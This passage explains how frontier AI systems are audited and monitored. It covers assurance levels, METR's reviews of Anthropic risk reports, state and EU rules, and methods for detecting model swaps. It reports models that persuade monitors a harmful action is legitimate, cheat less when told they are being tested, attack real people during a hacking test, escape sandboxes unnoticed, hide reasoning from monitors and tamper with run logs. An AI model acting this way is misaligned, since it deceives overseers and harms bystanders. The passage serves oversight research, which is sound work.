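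An AI system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. A chatbot that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may supply harmless-looking pieces of the plan in several others, or become more dangerous when software lets it use tools and work for hours. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use. The auditor therefore has to test the model together with the controls around it.

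Security is another weak point. A company may protect its public service well but keep the model's parameters on poorly guarded servers, where someone could copy them and run the model without its filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

An auditor of the whole company therefore looks at its computing hardware and its management as well as its models. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and its records show how it used 92,000 of them last year. The other 8,000 may have sat idle, or the developer may have used them to train a model it has not disclosed. Auditors examine management partly because they rely on documents that employees wrote and need to know who wrote them and under what pressures. Interviews can also uncover a habit of cutting corners that no written policy would mention.

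METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which examined the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly meaning agents operating outside their developer's control. Tests of the companies' public products would have revealed little about that risk.

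### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a company can mean a few weeks of testing or years of supervision, and readers need to know which they are relying on. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

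Each level in the table includes the access given at the levels below it. The last row gives Brundage and colleagues' forecasts from January 2026.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff interviews | Full view of all models and training data; any process and all relevant staff | Tamper-evident records; physical sites at short notice |
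| Methods | Standard tests for dangerous abilities; review of documents; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attempts to break safeguards; comparing decisions with policy | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
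| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
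| When feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The main difference between levels 1 and 2 is where the evidence comes from. Suppose a developer says that its model failed an internal test of whether it could help design a pathogen. A level 1 auditor reads the results, runs a standard test and otherwise relies on what the developer says. A level 2 auditor repeats the developer's test and checks whether the developer omitted other tests with less favourable results. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries would not call a level 1 engagement an audit.

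Level 2 auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 3 auditors largely drop that assumption, but when the stakes are very high, someone who believes the company would take any chance to cheat still can't rely on their findings. Level 4 is meant for such cases. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for level 4 from arms control, and suggest that governments might need it to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

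For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. The leaders could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year had a system within three months of the best available.

They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. But even if a level 2 audit cost five times their minimum estimate, a company at the threshold in New York's law, $500 million in annual revenue, would spend only 1 percent of that revenue on the audit. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from getting one. Level 2 depends more on protecting trade secrets and agreeing on standard methods.

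### What outside assessors have done since January 2026

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, resembles level 1. METR (2026) could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, and ran a few tests. But it relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

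Other projects have tested safeguards from inside. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor a company's internal AI agents. Both exercises, one at Anthropic (results published in March 2026) and one at OpenAI (results published in October), uncovered new vulnerabilities. A level 2 auditor would do this kind of work but would also examine much else.

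In October, Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. The six can watch how the company trains its models and how its safeguards work. Other METR staff cannot see their work.

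Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its analysis. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR can tell readers how much access it had. Anthropic's other outside assessors have weaker rights. Those with the least access see only what Anthropic selects and need its approval to publish.

This goes well beyond level 1 and has some features of level 3, because the team can observe training as it happens. But a level 3 auditor could examine any system or decision, whereas Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. It says it withholds the architecture because assessors also work with competitors, so a leak would be damaging, and because the details seldom matter for judging risk. That is plausible, and Anthropic says it can make exceptions, but the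 company decides when the details matter.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review it had carried out under older and much stricter terms. The review covered the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026.

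Anthropic supported that conclusion with eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from the faults it already knew about or from hidden faults that appear only in particular circumstances, and it thought a severe hidden fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely. Two more claims concerned safeguards, which Anthropic thought would probably limit the damage if a misaligned model did act, though it was less confident of this for a fault that affected everything the model did. It also claimed that it had considered the right threats and that there was little risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model. Anthropic listed reasons for doubt as well, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

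Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that their review is fairly lightweight and that they worked only from the internal version of the report, without access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion after hearing its comments.

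They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and did not trust its methods to detect a high risk if there had been one.

春夏冬 sets out their reasons. The first is that the reviewers considered Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. For example, it left out the possibility that a model might persuade the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later did in real incidents.

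Some of those incidents also fitted the description of a severe fault that appears only in particular circumstances, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. The reviewers therefore came to doubt that whole argument.

The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested and saw a higher risk that models would sabotage safety research. They recommended testing the monitoring end to end by trying to defeat it, and adding to the analysis the danger that AI might corrupt the company's own safety decisions.

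### Why METR agreed with an argument it found inadequate

The risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe can be low even if the argument for low risk is weak. Such a model causes a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one, it tries, and the safeguards fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance that today's models are capable enough. The overall risk is then at most 1 percent, even if we assume that a capable model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail.

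If a later model had a 60 percent chance of being capable enough, the developer would have to show that the chance of such a model trying and getting past the safeguards was below about 1.7 percent to keep the overall risk at 1 percent. The developer would then have to rely almost entirely on evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found weak. METR's agreement therefore applies only to the models of July 2026 and gives no assurance about much stronger ones.

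METR's doubt about the methods matters because they might produce a reassuring verdict even when the risk is high. Suppose the methods would produce the verdict "low risk" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. The company would then probably publish much the same conclusion in either case, and a reader who was 80 percent confident beforehand that the risk was low would be only about 84 percent confident after reading the verdict.

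METR agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the argument for it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who could only mark the conclusion right or wrong would have had to pass the report, and nobody would have learned about the survey's flaws.

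### What the law requires

Anthropic admitted METR's team voluntarily and set most of the terms. By contrast, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

California and New York have so far relied on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which also makes developers register, requires a published framework from January 2027. Outsiders can compare a company's framework with the conduct they can see, but most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. Officials may not know that a developer has ignored its framework until an employee tells them or something goes wrong. In a yearly audit, an auditor checks whether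 the developer is following its framework even if nobody has complained.

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or half-yearly reviews of a company's governance and security, with separate reviews for major releases and serious incidents. In September 2026, METR published evaluations of two Anthropic models three weeks apart. An auditor who came once a year would examine many models only after customers had started using them, and could do little more than check whether the company had followed its procedures at the time.

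The depth of the Illinois audits will matter at least as much as their frequency. If auditors mainly read documents and interview managers, readers should treat the result as level 1, whatever its legal label. To reach level 2, auditors would have to repeat some of the company's tests and read the records of its release decisions.

The EU's approach is closer to a test of each model. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to have independent outside evaluators, as well as their own testers, assess models that pose large-scale risks. A company can do without the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In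 the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators under the code can therefore examine a model before its release, which a yearly audit often cannot do. But because their task is to evaluate the model, they could do it well and never learn that the company's managers had overruled its safety staff. Illinois and the EU would each benefit from copying the other. A developer's yearly audit could then cover its decisions and security, while outside evaluators tested each major model as it arrived.

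### Whether these audits can show more than consistency

The obvious standard for an audit is the framework that the company published, but critics object that this can only show whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. Its new model scores 48, and the auditor repeats the test, gets the same score and confirms that the release followed the rules. If models become dangerous at 30, the audit is accurate but the public is still at risk. The recruitment firm also chose its own error limit of 15 percent, but much less was at stake.

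A developer can also change its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need to revise their rules as they learn more, but an auditor who looked only at the current framework could report full compliance both before and after a company abandoned its most important promise. At the least, the auditor should report what changed since the last audit and why.

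Cotra (2026), who has investigated AI incidents for METR, takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore thinks outside assessors should spend less effort confirming companies' claims and more effort producing their own evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them.

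The usual remedy for a weak framework is an external standard. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and choose their own measures. This would expose a developer that was more careless than its competitors, but it would not help if all of them were careless in the same way. If Cotra is right, nobody yet knows what an adequate standard would be.

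METR's reviews suggest a better reply, which is that auditors can check whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion without an agreed standard of safety. The reviewers did this when they noticed that a benchmark left out an obvious way of deceiving a monitor, and that a missing survey answer had been counted as a "no". An auditor can do the same with any framework, including a weak one, and can ask whether a score of 50 is a sensible limit as well as whether the model stayed below it. This doesn't establish that the company is safe, but it is much more informative than finding that the company kept its commitments.

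Auditors who see the right documents can also check whether a developer's public and private statements are consistent. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

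Outsiders cannot easily check METR's judgement, however. For a separate assessment, METR spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

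Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one. Companies could also learn from each other's safety work, which they seldom share privately with competitors. Anthropic's argument for secrecy is serious when the evidence concerns how to train better models faster, since publishing it could add to the danger, but weaker when it concerns how often a company's monitoring failed. In their review of the misalignment section, METR's staff recommended that Anthropic release four pieces of information it had withheld from the public.

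## Whether the system in use is the one that was checked

By November 2026, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that METR's review of the company's risk report did not cover. Like audits, register entries and certificates describe a system at one time and in one setting, but people encounter it later and in other settings.

### How a correct finding goes out of date

The system in use can differ from the one that was checked, most obviously because the provider has changed the model. Most companies that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, do not run it themselves. Their software sends text to the provider's servers through an interface called an API and receives a reply. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money or replace it with another, and the customer's software will keep working. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM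 APIs* (2026) also includes unintended changes, such as a routing error that sends requests to a badly configured server.

The model can also stay the same while its instructions or settings change. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received answers from a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who had tested the model without its system prompt would have had no reason to withdraw the findings. Customers change settings too. If the welfare office in the earlier example investigated 1,000 people a month instead of 500, it would investigate at least twice as many innocent people with the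 same software.

A system's error rate can change after an audit because the people it assesses have changed, even if the software has not. Suppose a fraud tool wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claimants who are employees and 20 percent of those who are self-employed. When the auditor tests it, one in ten honest claimants is self-employed, so the tool wrongly flags 6.5 percent of honest claimants overall. A year later, after a change in the benefit rules, four in ten are self-employed and the tool wrongly flags 11 percent.

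Finally, a system may behave differently when someone tests it. The auditor's finding is then wrong about ordinary use from the start, and comparing software versions will not reveal the mistake.

### Comparing a live service with a reference model

To check whether a provider serves the model it advertises, an auditor needs a trustworthy copy to compare it with, called a reference model. Anyone can download one if the model is open-weight. However, two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently, because LLMs choose their words partly at random and small differences in hardware and software can also change the result. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, switched off the random choice and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the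 researchers' copies.

Auditors therefore compare patterns across many answers. In one test, the auditor measures how often two answers from the reference agree, how often two answers from the live service agree, and how often an answer from the reference agrees with one from the live service. The score is the first figure plus the second, minus twice the third.

Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, while the live service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Two answers from the live service match with probability 0.5, as does a pair with one answer from each. The score adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.08. It would be zero if both services gave the two answers in the same proportions. For longer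 answers, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor has to decide how high a score is suspicious. The auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, calculates the score again, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a score as high as the real one, the auditor concludes that the services differ. With this rule, the auditor wrongly accuses an honest provider in about 5 percent of tests.

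Cai and colleagues used this test to check whether a provider had swapped in a "quantised" model, whose parameters are stored less precisely to save memory. They took 25 prompts from Wikipedia in several languages and compared answers of up to 50 tokens, with 1,000 random splits per test. For the smaller models, the test detected the swap less than 20 percent of the time and usually about 5 percent, which is no better than its false alarm rate. It worked better for larger models if every answer came from the quantised version. When only a fifth of the answers did, it again did no better than chance.

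Other methods that rely on text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each version's writing, but the classifiers were right about half the time, which is roughly chance. The same technique can tell different companies' models apart about 98 percent of the time. Standard exams were hardly more useful, since a quantised version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 77.84 on a general knowledge test and the original scored 78.17. Asking a model to identify itself might reveal the name of its model family, but not its size or whether anyone had compressed it.

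A swap this hard to notice may reasonably matter little to a customer, but it can matter to an auditor, whose findings may concern rare behaviour that can change while the averages hardly move. If a model that refused 99.9 percent of dangerous requests now refuses 99 percent, it fails to refuse them ten times as often, though its exam scores could be the same.

### Tests that watch for changes

Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities. An LLM gives every possible next token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones along with the text. These numbers are very sensitive to changes in the model, but they also vary a little with the hardware, so the auditor still needs a statistical test.

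Chauvin and colleagues built a very cheap test for changes to a model. They send the single letter "x" to a service, ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the possible tokens. They repeat this many times, average each token's log probability and compare the averages from two periods, again using random splits to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, the test could detect a single step of further training. A form of training that alters the model much less was hard for every method to detect.

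At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, while the test that compares answers would cost $146 and one based on exam questions would cost $332. An earlier project that tested five LLMs four times a day closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed because the published parameters do. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and some may have been harmless adjustments to the servers.

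The services averaged 0.86 suspected changes each per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, a service would have an e^−0.86, or about 42 percent, chance of going a full year without one, so a service audited once a year would more likely than not have changed before the next audit. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes a year, while the researchers found none in 19 OpenAI services.

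An alarm from this test means only that something has changed. It could be the model, its instructions or the servers, and the change could be an improvement. An alarm is a reason to repeat the audit's main tests. The auditor should also record the log probabilities on the day of the audit. Without that record, later readings can reveal a change between March and April but not whether the April service matches the one audited in January. Only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, returned log probabilities.

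In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), the auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how probable the live service's answers are, adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still surprisingly improbable. The method stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 honest services, and it could detect a substitution affecting 10 percent of answers with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents. This result may not be directly comparable with the earlier failure at 20 percent, because the difficulty of detecting a substitute depends on how closely it resembles the original.

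The other paper, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), is about companies that resell access to models. It covers 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families, whose parameters are secret. An auditor without a copy of such a model has to build the reference from a service known to be genuine. This can expose a substitution by a reseller, but not one by the developer if the reference comes from the developer's own service.

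Identifying a model also does not confirm that it behaves as before. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes 42 LLM versions with over 95 percent accuracy using only eight questions. It warns, however, that behaviour can change while the provider still considers the model the same. An audit may then be out of date even though the provider honestly says the model has not changed.

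All these tests depend on the auditor receiving the same service as everyone else. A dishonest provider could behave differently under audit, and no test that relies only on questions and answers can fully rule this out.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check a provider's claim without trusting the provider or seeing its model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An audit that used one would work roughly as follows:

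1. The company publishes a "commitment" to its model, a short code calculated from the parameters. The code does not reveal them, and the company cannot later substitute other parameters without the mismatch showing.
2. The company and the auditor agree on a calculation, such as running the model on 1,000 test cases and counting the errors.
3. The company does the calculation on its own computers and produces a proof that a model matching the commitment gave that result.
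4. The auditor, or anyone else, checks the proof with a short program.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the three guarantees behind such a proof. If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the check succeeds. If the check succeeds, the company has a model that fits the statement. The auditor learns only that such a model exists.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. With its system, ZKAudit, a company commits to its training data as well as its parameters and proves that it obtained those parameters by training on that data. A copyright owner could then learn whether the data included a particular work without the company opening its files. The system keeps the parameters and data secret but reveals the model's design. It was demonstrated on simple recommender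 systems and image classifiers, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Proofs about LLMs take much longer to produce. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the size of the larger models Cai and colleagues tested. If each proof took five minutes, one machine producing them one at a time would need more than ten days for an audit of 3,000 answers. That could be acceptable for a yearly audit, but a chatbot could not make its users wait five minutes for each reply. Proofs of training are less developed. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are beginning to build prototypes but still have to work out how to scale them beyond toy examples.

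*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where the evidence must be verifiable without trusting any hardware. For a busy service, it recommends proving only a sample of the answers or using secure hardware.

The technique may suit governments better than chatbot companies for now, because many public bodies use small models. The survey mentions a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and its data confidential. A welfare office worried that cheats would adapt to its scoring could publish a similar proof and keep the factors behind the score secret.

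The proof covers only the calculation. Someone must still confirm that the test cases resemble real claimants, that the error measure is the right one, and that the data the company committed to is genuine. A proof that a committed model passed a test in January does not show that the same model handled a claim in June. To show that, the office would need a further proof for the June claim.

### Hardware that signs the result

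Secure hardware gives a similar assurance at a much lower cost, but requires trust in the company that made the chip. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside one:

1. The protected area loads the model, the test and the program that runs them, and calculates a code for each that would change if anyone altered it.
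2. The program runs the test there, so the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot change the result.
3. The chip signs a statement that lists the codes and the result, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. A reader checks the signature, and compares the codes with those of the model and test that the auditor approved.

The same chips can then run the live service and sign a statement that the model now answering customers has the code recorded in the audit. This would catch an unannounced swap of models almost immediately, without statistical tests.

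Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a model with 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI data centres. With 64 requests at once, the protected service produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of under 3 percent, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With only one request at a time, it lost 15 percent of its speed, but commercial services seldom handle so few requests. The experiment did not cover models so large that they need many chips working together.

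| | Statistical comparison | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | A live service's answers differ from a reference | A committed model gave an answer, passed a test or came from certain data | Which model and program ran, and with what result |
| What the provider must do | Nothing, though the cheapest test needs log probabilities | Publish a commitment and produce proofs | Use suitable chips and supply signed statements |
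| Cost | From a few cents | Several minutes per proof for 13 billion parameters | Under 3 percent of output on a busy server with 8 billion parameters |
| What an outsider must still trust | The reference, and equal treatment of auditors and customers | The committed data and the choice of test | The chip's maker, the code it ran and the choice of test |

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges the dependence on hardware makers and cites BadRAM, a practical attack on protected areas of this kind. The need to trust the code is easier to overlook. A signature proves that a certain program ran, but a reader also has to know what that program does. Cai and colleagues therefore conclude that the software serving the model would need open-source components, and that someone must publish and check the codes for each model. Providers also have to adopt the hardware, and customers cannot force them to.

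### When a model suspects a test

Even perfect proof that the model in use is the one that was audited would not show that it behaves the same way in use as it did during the audit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, AISI warned that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

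Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests on such a model and sees no misconduct. If the model would act the same way in real use, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 percent. But if the model might behave better when it suspects a test, only the 40 runs in which it expressed no suspicion are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and they only show that the rate is below about 7 percent. Even those 40 may be doubtful, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

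This is the worst case, because a model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act normally. So the auditor also needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and the evidence on this is mixed.

In November, the researcher peralice gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that it could complete by cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very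 tentative. If they hold up, an auditor who found in 2025 that announcing a test made little difference could not assume that this is still true.

Anthropic found similar evidence in its own tests. It examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's results.

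A model can do worse in a safety test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, improving its results if the stated purpose was correct and harming them if it was wrong. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has mistaken the test for a measure of something else, such as persistence.

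Failures in tests can still count against a system. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Their case supports this well, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage.

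A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. A failure shows that the model can act badly when it holds some belief about its situation, and it might form that belief in real use. How much a pass shows depends on how similar the test was to real use.

One remedy is to make the test closely resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had unreleased models write the next reply. These models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models in real use did, and much less often than in traditional tests.

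Before looking at the real figures, the OpenAI researchers fixed their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. Tests built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. But over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for one kind of cheating, and the real figure was 35.2.

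The method has limits that an auditor should report. It covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations but excluded business customers and file attachments. It provides little information about events rarer than about three in 100,000, and the worst outcomes are likely to be that rare. Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's conversations, but when Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats, their forecasts were weaker but still informative.

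### Monitoring, records and findings that expire

Nobody can test in advance for every later change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting an earlier model work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. The institute concludes that tests before release remain necessary but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation.

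Of these methods, live monitoring can detect the most kinds of change. Regularly comparing the system with measurements from the day of the audit can reveal a changed model or system prompt within hours. Tracking who uses the system and how often staff overturn its results can reveal a change in the population. Monitoring also provides data on real use, which is what the auditor wanted to know about.

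But models are getting better at escaping notice. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which is a problem for monitors that read it.

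Logs help investigators check a system after it has been used. If a claimant appeals against a decision from last March, a good log records which version of the software scored her, with which settings and on what data, so an investigator can tell whether the audit covered the system as it was used. Logs do not prevent anything, and they are useful only if they are accurate. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, which is a good reason to keep logs where the system cannot edit them.

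Of these tools, only incident reports work without anyone having guessed what might change. A person who loses a benefit by mistake can report it without knowing whether the cause was a new model, a new threshold or a new benefit rule. But someone must first be harmed and realise that software was involved. A lack of reports therefore proves little, as New York's two complaints about hiring tools showed.

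Last, auditors can write the limits into the finding. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions no longer holds. For the welfare office, an auditor might write that the error rates apply for at most a year, and only while the office uses version 4.2 of the software, conducts no more than 500 investigations a month, and has less than 15 percent self-employed claimants. This would be stricter than the EU's rule on substantial modifications, which lets a provider plan for changes in advance.

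| | Changed model | Changed software or settings | Changed users or data | Different behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Detects it, if the auditor recorded a baseline | Detects it if outputs change, but may miss new office procedures | Detects it if someone counts users and results | Observes real use, but a model may notice the monitor |
| Logs | Show afterwards which version ran | Show afterwards which settings applied | Show afterwards which data went in | Allow a comparison of test runs with real ones |
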